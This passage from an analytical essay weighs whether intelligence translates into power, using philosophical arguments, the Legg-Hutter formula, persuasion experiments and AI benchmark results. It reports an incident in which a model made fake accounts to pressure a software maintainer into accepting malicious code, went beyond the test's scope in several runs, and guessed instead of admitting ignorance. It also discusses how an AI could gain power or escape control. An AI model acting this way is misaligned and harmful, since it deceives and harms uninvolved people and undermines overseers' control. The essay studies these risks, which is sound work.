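The argument depends on those outside limits staying in place. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits "are (and should be)" external, and they acknowledge that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. A company that gives an AI agent its passwords, budget and hiring decisions removes several of these limits without changing the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

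They did make the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought computation alone gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting. AI systems have since beaten human experts in some tests of persuasion, though not specifically at getting people to act against their own interests.

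### Diminishing returns

Another sceptical argument is that intelligence helps only up to a point. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, the political commentator Richard Hanania argues that extra intelligence stops helping when a problem is either too easy or too hard. Once somebody understands that 5 × 5 = 25, being cleverer doesn't help them understand it better. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably have more sensible ideas about how to bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He also says that no amount of intelligence would get Xi Jinping to resign and move to America.

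He applies this to Bostrom's story of the AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. Programs became superhuman at chess by playing huge numbers of practice games, which worked because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. A simulated world is only a model, and the AI would have to test it against the real world, which it doesn't yet control, to find out whether it was any good. Social complexity also grows quickly with group size, since three people form 3 pairs and six people form 15.

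The AI could instead improvise, winning over a few engineers first, then a company, then a government. Hanania replies that each step would be harder than the last, and that the delay would give people time to respond, perhaps with other AIs. A sufficiently clever paperclip maximiser might realise this and settle for making its company more efficient. He says he is a novice on AI and has low confidence in the argument.

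The Xi example proves less than it seems to, because an AI seeking power wouldn't need to achieve one absurd goal chosen in advance. It could look for the easiest route, which might not require persuading many people. One reader of Hanania's essay suggested that an AI could design a deadly contagious disease along with a vaccine that left people blind. That plan is far-fetched, but it shows that scientific skill could help an AI gain power even if it had no political skill.

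Grace discusses the same issue in terms of "headroom", the room for improvement above human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, since a careful person never loses. But in a contest such as a war or a lawsuit, a slightly better performance can decide who wins, even if both sides are already very good. Gaining power often means winning such contests, so Hanania's argument is weaker for power than for questions such as what world GDP will be in 2250. However, an advantage lasts only until rivals catch up.

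Hanania also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity. The paperclip story seems to assume a scale on which a fly has an IQ of 4, an ape 40, an ordinary person 100, a genius 160, and a superintelligence a thousand or a million. In an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Hanania suggested that arguments over the g factor had primed people to think this way. The g factor is a statistical summary of the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker had already objected to the idea of intelligence as a kind of potion that can solve any problem.

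The g factor describes differences among people, so abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Pocket calculators are superb at arithmetic and can't do anything else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up a category proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider, "savant" AI, which is superhuman at some things and far below human level at others. Patel's argument relies on a machine of this kind, one that excels at physics but has no political sense. But companies may not stop there, since they can also train AI to sell, negotiate and manage people.

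### Humans and mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, accept most of what Patel says about politicians. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they don't dispute that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars, or that nerds don't run the world. But they use "intelligence" to mean "the property that separates humans from mice", not the quality that distinguishes nerds from jocks.

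On this view, intelligence includes whatever let people walk on the moon, but also what lets an orator move a crowd to tears and a soldier aim a rifle. Charisma comes from processes in the brain, even if the charismatic person has no conscious control over them. The term "artificial intelligence" therefore covers more than "artificial book smarts".

Yudkowsky has argued this way since at least 2007, when he made the remark about charisma and kidneys in *The Power of Intelligence*. Soon afterwards he was defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online introduction to AI risk, explains that optimisation means steering the future towards a goal, and "cross-domain" means being able to do that in unfamiliar areas. For example, a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can watch both and then build a dam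 with a honeycomb structure.

The word "efficient" is there to answer an objection similar to the one about Stalin. If Bill Gates gave somebody ten billion dollars, that person could achieve many more goals but wouldn't be any more intelligent. The chapter therefore divides a person's power to achieve goals by the resources they use. Stalin had a party, a secret police and the Red Army, which lowers his score a lot, and a penniless exile who talked his way into a government might score higher.

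But once the definition leaves out resources, intelligence no longer amounts to power, and the second step in the case for AI risk needs an argument again. An AI could use its resources extremely efficiently and still have very few of them. People worried about AI risk usually reply that an efficient agent can turn a small amount of money or access into a larger one. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how the world works and doesn't follow from the definition.

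Grace argues that people are powerful largely because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations, which the comparison with mice also leaves out. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, carried by ships that other people invented. If Grace is right, an AI only as clever as one person would be nearly powerless on its own, like the Stone Age genius.

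Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the ability to learn from others is part of what separates humans from mice. Grace accepts that AI systems can probably take in humanity's written knowledge better than people can. But they can't get a legal right to own property, a seat in parliament or a reputation for honesty by reading, and people may refuse them these things. Grace notes that AI systems start with a serious disadvantage as employees, because nobody understands them well enough to be sure what they value.

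### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give a mathematical version of the goal-achievement definition, which makes it clearer what counts as intelligence. They wanted a measure that would apply to people, animals and any machine. In their model, an agent takes actions and an environment responds with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

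Their measure adds up an agent's performance in every environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment. Its rewards determine what counts as success, so each environment has a goal built in.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
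- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
- **Σ** means "add up", and **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

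The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another gets about a millionth of the weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only tracks which actions have led to reward would score higher.

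The formula clearly doesn't fit the picture of intelligence as calculation, but it doesn't give much weight to social cunning either. A program that describes an environment with people in it must describe the people, which presumably takes a great many bits. Any one such environment therefore has almost no weight, and an agent could be hopeless in a parliament and lose next to nothing from its score. These environments might carry more weight if the laws of physics are simple, because a fairly short program could then generate a whole universe, parliaments included, though it would also have to specify where in that universe the agent is. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

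Whether social skill counts thus depends on the choice of environments and weights. If E contained only boardrooms, elections and family dinners, a master politician would score near the top, while a set of arithmetic problems would favour the calculator. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter argue that switching between reasonable languages changes K by only a small constant, but K is in the exponent, so a change of 20 bits alters a weight by a factor of about a million.

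Others have challenged the weights more directly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, point out that any such sum assumes that performances in different environments are comparable. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works very well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, and some researchers deny that there is any neutral way to average the two performances.

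The formula handles Stalin better than Patel's verbal definition does. Stalin's army is part of the environment, μ, not the agent, π, so it adds nothing to his intelligence. His score depends on how well his way of choosing actions would work across all environments, including those in which he has no army. For the same reason, though, a high score doesn't guarantee power in any particular environment. Patel is talking about only one, the actual world, where an agent's starting position matters a great deal.

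### What differences between people can show

Patel's examples are all people, and his main statistical evidence is also about people. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he notes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income. But people may be too similar to one another for this correlation to show that more intelligence would bring a machine only a little more power.

When everyone in a sample is alike in some respect, that respect can't explain much about how they differ. Engine power is a good guide to top speed across everything from lawnmowers to racing cars. Among Formula One cars, whose engines are nearly equal, it is a poor guide, and the driver and the tyres matter more. Statisticians call this range restriction, and a standard formula describes it:

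r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation over the wide range and r′ is the correlation over the narrow one. The remaining symbol, u, is the spread of the narrow group divided by the spread of the wide one, with both spreads measured as standard deviations. Suppose that intelligence and power have a correlation of 0.8 across a range running from mice to people and beyond, and that people alone are spread only a tenth as widely. Then:

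r′ = (0.8 × 0.1) / √(1 + 0.64 × (0.01 − 1)) = 0.08 / 0.605 ≈ 0.13

Over the wide range, intelligence accounts for 64% of the variation in power. Among people it accounts for less than 2%, because the differences in intelligence are a tenth as large while luck, charm and family connections vary as much as ever. A given increase in intelligence still brings the same extra power. The physicists could therefore fail to run the world even if intelligence were overwhelmingly important to the differences in power between species.

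Even without any narrowing of the range, the most intelligent people would rarely be the most powerful. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8. Someone more intelligent than all but about one person in 30,000 would, on average, be more powerful than all but about one in 1,500. In a large country, thousands of less intelligent people would have more power than that person. One reader of Patel's essay made the point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

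The numbers in the range-restriction example are invented, and the formula relies on assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for intelligence and power. The relationship between the two must be linear, with the same amount of scatter at every level of intelligence. The narrow group must have been selected from the wide one only by intelligence or by things unrelated to power. Mice, people and machines must also all fit on a single scale, which Hanania doubts.

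The example doesn't prove the worriers right either. We would see a correlation of 0.13 among people if the correlation over the wide range were 0.8, but we could also see it if intelligence brought very little power anywhere. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence from outside the human range. Applied in reverse, the formula turns a correlation of 0.3 among people into 0.95 over a range ten times as wide, but it assumes that the straight line continues. If Hanania is right about diminishing returns, the line flattens somewhere above human level, and human data can't show where.

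Comparisons with other species don't settle whether intelligence brings power either. People dominate mice, but they also have hands, language and thousands of years of accumulated culture, so the difference in power isn't due to individual intelligence alone. Grace adds that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Still, because of range restriction, the sceptic's favourite evidence, physicists' lack of power, is a poor reason for confidence that a much more intelligent machine would lack it too.

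### Many copies

Patel's better argument concerns groups. He says that national IQ is strongly correlated with national outcomes, even though individual IQ and income are not, because people in smarter societies save more and cooperate better. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick gained little power from his intelligence, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build an empire. This example is persuasive without the national figures, which are weak evidence of cause. Rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores.

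One reply to the argument that power belongs to clever groups is that an AI can be a group. A reader of Patel's essay observed that a single AI can copy itself and share memories, and that AIs face fewer barriers to communicating with each other than with people. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader imagined thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals, with the understanding of a great physicist and the social instincts of Trump. Only the available computing power would limit the number of copies.

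Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. We therefore shouldn't expect an AI slightly cleverer than one person to produce better weapons than a whole society. A hundred thousand copies of that AI might do so, but they would still need uranium and factories.

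Copies might not cooperate as smoothly as these readers assume. Two copies of the same model may have different instructions, work for rival owners and pursue different goals. They would also have the same blind spots, whereas a society can benefit from people who think differently. Grace notes that any money the copies earn will usually go to the company that owns them, so they might do as much work as an empire without gaining its wealth or power.

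The reply answers the Trevithick example better than the Trump example. Many AI copies could do the work of the inventors, engineers and planners who made Britain strong, but they couldn't supply the belief of hundreds of millions of people that a government is legitimate. Patel thinks Trump's authority comes from that belief. An AI collective would have to win that trust, work through a human leader who has it, or become strong enough to do without it.

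### Disagreement about the word and about the world

Some of this dispute is purely verbal. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* compares it to the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Two people can disagree about the answer while agreeing about everything that happened in the forest, because one uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience in somebody's mind. The solution is to ban the disputed word and say what one means instead, as in the party game Taboo.

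Patel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about a good deal once the word "intelligence" is set aside. They all think that skill at physics rarely puts a person in charge of a country, that charm and political instinct help, and that a machine could in principle have both. When Patel says intelligence is not power, and Yudkowsky and Soares say sceptics define intelligence too narrowly, they may be describing the same facts.

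But several disagreements remain despite the ban. People disagree about whether training AI to write code and do science will also make it good at handling people, or whether that takes separate training. They also disagree about how much a large advantage in planning is worth against opponents who have laws, armies and AI of their own, and about how much authority people will hand to machines that do useful work. Two people who defined intelligence in the same way could still give opposite answers to these questions. This fits with Koçak and colleagues' finding that only a small share of disputes among podcast guests were about definitions.

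Oldenburg and colleagues think that differences between conceptions of intelligence are about more than wording. They divide AI researchers into realists, who see intelligence as one universal capacity, and pluralists, who see it as many abilities tied to particular settings. Most people fall somewhere between the two. When larger models do better on many tests, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees improvement on those tests. Realists therefore worry mainly about superintelligence, and pluralists about various more immediate harms, each needing its own remedy.

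If this were established, it would come close to showing the missing connection, at least for researchers, between what people think intelligence is and how dangerous they think AI will be. But Oldenburg and colleagues infer it from published work, without surveying anyone, and they say that many researchers have never stated their assumptions. One of the eight items on their checklist for identifying realists and pluralists is which AI risks the person focuses on, so a researcher who worries about superintelligence counts as more of a realist partly because of that worry. Testing the link would require classifying researchers without looking at their views on risk, then asking about those views separately.

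Disagreements over what "intelligence" means can also affect how less expert audiences judge the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*, mostly talks past them. He argued that evolution on the savannah had no reason to make people perfect forecasters. They had already said that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, so they thought he was answering a claim they hadn't made. If people who write about AI for a living can misread each other, a newspaper reader has little chance of noticing which sense of "intelligence" a warning relies on. A reader who takes "superintelligence" to mean "a better physicist" may dismiss the danger without considering whether the machine could also persuade and plan. If the reader takes it to mean "better at getting whatever it wants", they may accept the danger without noticing that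 this definition already assumes the power.

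## Tests of AI systems on calculation, knowledge and persuasion

People expect different things of an intelligent machine depending on whether they imagine a calculator, a professor or a politician. Arguments about superintelligence concern machines that nobody has built, but the AI systems of late 2026 were capable enough to compare with each of these pictures, and test results can show that some of the expectations were wrong.

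### Calculation and mathematical proof

A person who thinks of intelligence as calculation would have expected AI to be fast, exact and unoriginal, and to do arithmetic without taking over the work of mathematicians.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving every point of a space while keeping straight lines straight. When a globe spins, for example, the points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an "invariant subspace" of the rotation. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator (one that can't stretch things without limit) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also maps some smaller subspace into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*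 (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that an internal Claude model built an operator that has no such subspace, which proves that the answer is no. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

A pocket calculator follows a procedure that always ends in the answer, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of logic, whether it has a proof. A machine could search for a proof by trying every possible sequence of steps, but with 20 reasonable choices at each of 50 steps, it would face about 10^65 sequences, too many for any computer to try. The model needed a way to judge which ideas were worth pursuing, and it also had to invent the operator.

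The prediction that AI systems would be exact was also poor. In October, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error, a mistake people would hardly expect from a calculator. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten.

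Someone who sees intelligence as calculation could fairly reply that proving theorems has never given anyone control of a company. There is also reason to be cautious about generalizing from mathematics, which is convenient for training because computers can check many proofs automatically. Handling people is a "fuzzy" task, meaning one that is hard to mark right or wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, treats it as an open question whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to fuzzy ones.

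### Knowledge and guessing

Answering most factual questions and admitting when it can't are separate abilities for a machine, but someone who pictures an intelligent being as a professor would expect a machine that has read almost everything to have both.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures their accuracy and "hallucination rate" with a quiz called AA-Omniscience. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%. The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates aren't perfectly comparable, because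 the models didn't all run at the same effort setting, which controls how much computation they spend on an answer.

GPT-6.2 Astra guessed the most of these four models, but among all the models tested, only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. So a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often on the rest. To illustrate the guessing rates with invented accuracy figures, suppose that one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 400 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest. The first gives 236 wrong answers and the second gives 24.

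Professors vary, so either of the two could be more like one. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding guesses in its overall index, and a hospital might well reverse those weights. Even on trivia questions, how much a model knows is a poor guide to how honestly it deals with what it doesn't know. For AI risk, this is a slight reason to doubt that a model will behave well because it has read about good behaviour.

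### Persuasion against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people who persuade others in competitions or for a living. Someone who thinks of intelligence as social cunning might have doubted that a machine would ever be good with people.

Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with somebody who was trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

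The toughest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the comparison chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

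People can change a questionnaire answer without giving up any money, so Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment with donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers raised about 7p more per person than the comparison chat, and AI raised about 21p more than the same chat.

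AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave rather than from charm. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them. The limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, although averaging within groups makes that figure much higher than it would be for single conversations.

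This result fits poorly with the social cunning picture, in which a skilled persuader reads each listener and finds the right promise. The AI won more by supplying a lot of information. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier study of more than 42,000 people with similar findings. Models that used more facts were more persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the listener had little effect.

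Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether participants felt lied to had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many of the persuader's claims were false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The truth had no consistent advantage, but instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies.

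People's beliefs about machines may add to the effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought that an AI has no real opinions or only fixed ones, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. So dismissing AI as a mere program can make a person easier for it to persuade.

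When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, so they don't show how AI would compare with a trusted friend or a good salesman speaking in person.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

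People in these experiments had agreed to sit down and discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own openings. They built a chatbot service and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks they divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

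- **Covert persuasion:** the chatbot argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally.
- **Open persuasion:** the chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks, and then a chatbot openly argued against the person's view in one conversation.
- **Control:** the chatbot behaved normally, and the final conversation was about autumn.

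The researchers measured support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale built from three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 51% of the people covertly persuaded would be further towards the chatbot's side than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 64% after an open conversation.

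The chatbot rarely got a chance to argue. Even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the covert group never met a mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the effect by 0.51, because assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points:

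0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This estimates the effect on those who received the argument because of their group, assuming the group affected their opinions in no other way. The estimate is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so a lack of openings can't be the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open chat. The same two models moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate experiment where people had to discuss basic income with them, so poor models don't explain the smaller effect.

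A company determined to persuade its users might have more success, because the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and didn't train it to persuade. But a pushier chatbot would be easier to notice. Even with this one, the covert group was less willing than the control group to recommend the service and rated it as slightly more biased.

### What a single test can show

The two persuasion studies are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens once a persuasive conversation has started, while Velez and colleagues also measured how often one starts. Someone who read only one of the studies would get quite the wrong idea of how much influence AI has.

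A single success can show that a system is able to do something, but not how often it will. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer didn't accept it. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, uninvolved person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

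The incident shows that a model can resort to manipulating people while working on a technical problem. It is also a clear case of moral competence without matching moral motivation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. That rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had allowed open internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution.

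A failure shows even less, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, or with more time and better tools. If OpenAI's model had been tested on only a few of its 4,000 problems, it would quite likely have solved none and looked useless at research mathematics.

### Strange intelligence

A model that solves research problems and then mixes up a plus and a minus is hard to place on a scale from stupid to clever. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect such cases. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles typical human intelligence in what it can do or how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is stranger than either because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that hardly any human would make, sometimes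 within the same subject.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something close to the goal-achievement definition, in which an intelligence is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. They deny that anyone can turn this into a single number without choosing weights arbitrarily, which was also a problem with Legg and Hutter's formula. Two equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores.

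A high IQ score shows that an AI is good at IQ tests, but the AI may lack the other abilities that accompany a high score in people.

The same reasoning also counts against some criticisms of AI. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will mislabel it. Some critics take such errors as proof that the program understands nothing, because a person who mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have something badly wrong with them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which reliably fool people without showing that people are stupid.

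Their argument doesn't rule out superintelligence, however. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A system that beat people at everything would rank above them whatever weight each ability received. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is much less likely than one that keeps some weaknesses. This is reassuring only if the weaknesses matter in a contest with people, since a system could win despite being bad at unrelated tasks.

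### How the weights change the ranking

The weights matter in practice because people rank AI systems on a single scale. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis divides its weight equally among office work, coding, science, and a general category of knowledge and reasoning. None of the four covers dealing with people, which the shoppers and commuters Sternberg surveyed counted as part of intelligence.

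The choice of tests also affects the results. Artificial Analysis dropped a well-known science test in September 2026 because models had "saturated" it, meaning that the best ones scored too highly for the test to separate them. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the firm published that month, gave the model a score of 61 on the firm's index. By late October, after the firm had replaced several tests, the model scored 57. The lead of the best models over the best "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download and run, also grew from 3 points to 12 in the October version of the index.

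An invented example shows how two systems can swap places. System A scores 95 for calculation, 70 for knowledge and 30 for persuasion. System B scores 60, 65 and 85. Each overall score is the sum of the three scores, each multiplied by its weight:

| Weights (calculation, knowledge, persuasion) | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 74.5 | 66.5 | A |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 55.0 | 74.0 | B |

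The two systems are the same in both rows. With the weight on knowledge held at 0.3, B scores higher than A when the weight on persuasion exceeds about 0.29. Someone who pictures intelligence as calculation and someone who pictures it as social cunning could therefore read the same test results and disagree about which system is more intelligent, without either being mistaken.

An overall score may be the wrong measure of danger. If persuading people is how a machine gains power, System B could be the more dangerous of the two even in the row where it ranks lower.

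### Persuasion and power

AI systems have become good at persuasion, at least in text conversations, which some people thought would never happen. This should matter a good deal to anyone who pictures intelligence as social cunning, because AI now has part of the kind of intelligence that brings power, and their best reason for calm was that it never would.

But persuasion hasn't yet brought AI much power. Tadepalli notes that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, yet finds no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world. It may be too soon to tell, since American campaigns were still only experimenting with AI text messages in autumn 2026, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Simon thinks the hard part is getting people's attention, and cites an estimate that includes the cost of reaching voters: $48 to $75 per persuaded voter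 with AI, against $100 with traditional methods. That saving is useful, but it wouldn't be enough to give anyone control of a country. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperform standard campaign advertisements, though those advertisements have only small effects.

Any power gained through AI persuasion may go to people instead of machines. Hackenburg and colleagues find it hard to predict who would benefit. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, but power could also flow to whoever has the easiest access to the best systems, or to the companies that build those systems and decide which positions they argue for. A company's ability to sway opinion through its chatbot is a serious problem, but a different one from an AI escaping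 human control.

An AI seeking power for itself might need to win over only a few people with passwords, budgets or the authority to approve its work, rather than an electorate, and it could talk to each of them at length. Studies of mass opinion are little help in judging this, because a person who will give 21p to charity may still refuse to hand over a password. Persuading someone also doesn't transfer their authority, which Patel thinks is the main source of power. Persuasion would give an AI power only if the person had something useful to hand over and did so before the effect wore off.

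The view of intelligence as calculation thus led to the least accurate predictions of what AI could do by 2026, but its prediction that AI would gain no power of its own has held up so far. The reasoning behind that prediction, that AI is like a pocket calculator, is no longer sound because AI can now out-argue world champion debaters. Anyone who still expects AI to remain powerless has to rely on obstacles outside the machine, such as people's limited attention and their willingness to say no.

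## Surveys of how the public pictures AI

Few people follow the results of AI tests, so public opinion about AI risk probably depends more on what people imagine AI to be like. Researchers have tried to learn what people imagine by asking them for metaphors, definitions and reasons. The answers are only indirect evidence about folk conceptions of intelligence, because people's picture of AI can differ from their picture of intelligence. For example, someone who thinks intelligence is mostly the ability to understand other people may compare AI to a calculator and mean that it isn't really intelligent.

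### Twenty metaphors for AI

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 Americans a month what AI is like and why. They collected answers in 12 of the months between May 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, and August 2024. They asked for metaphors because people often struggle to describe their view of a complicated technology when asked directly. They removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, which left 11,790 valid metaphors.

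To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering program then found 50 groups of similar metaphors, which covered about 80% of the answers. The researchers read these groups and merged them by theme into 20 types, for example by combining metaphors about a chef mixing ingredients with metaphors about stringing ideas together. They added each leftover metaphor to the type it most resembled if the resemblance was strong enough, which left about a tenth of the metaphors unsorted. As with Sternberg's factors, the researchers chose the names of the types and, in part, how many there were.

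They also gave every metaphor three scores:

- **Human-likeness:** A language model estimates whether "he" or "she" would be a more probable word than "it" in place of "AI". "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like.
- **Warmth:** The researchers averaged the embeddings of many warm words and subtracted the average for cold words. The result is a direction that runs from cold to warm, and a metaphor scores between −1 and 1 depending on how closely its own embedding points that way.
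- **Competence:** The method is the same, with words for competence and incompetence.

The scores are unreliable for single answers. "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" both came out as warm, and "Like an imaginary friend" came out as cold. Averages over hundreds of metaphors are more trustworthy if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

### How the metaphors fit the three pictures

About half of the metaphors belong to types that roughly match one of the three pictures of intelligence:

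| Picture | Types of metaphor that fit best | Share of all metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | tool, brain, computer | 28% |
| Knowledge | search engine, library, teacher | 17% |
| Social skill | assistant, friend | 10% |

Cheng and colleagues didn't sort their types this way, and their types match this grouping only loosely. The "tool" type includes hammers and Swiss Army knives as well as calculators, and a brain can do much more than calculate. The other answers compared AI to robots, genies, children, mirrors, pets, the ocean and many other things.

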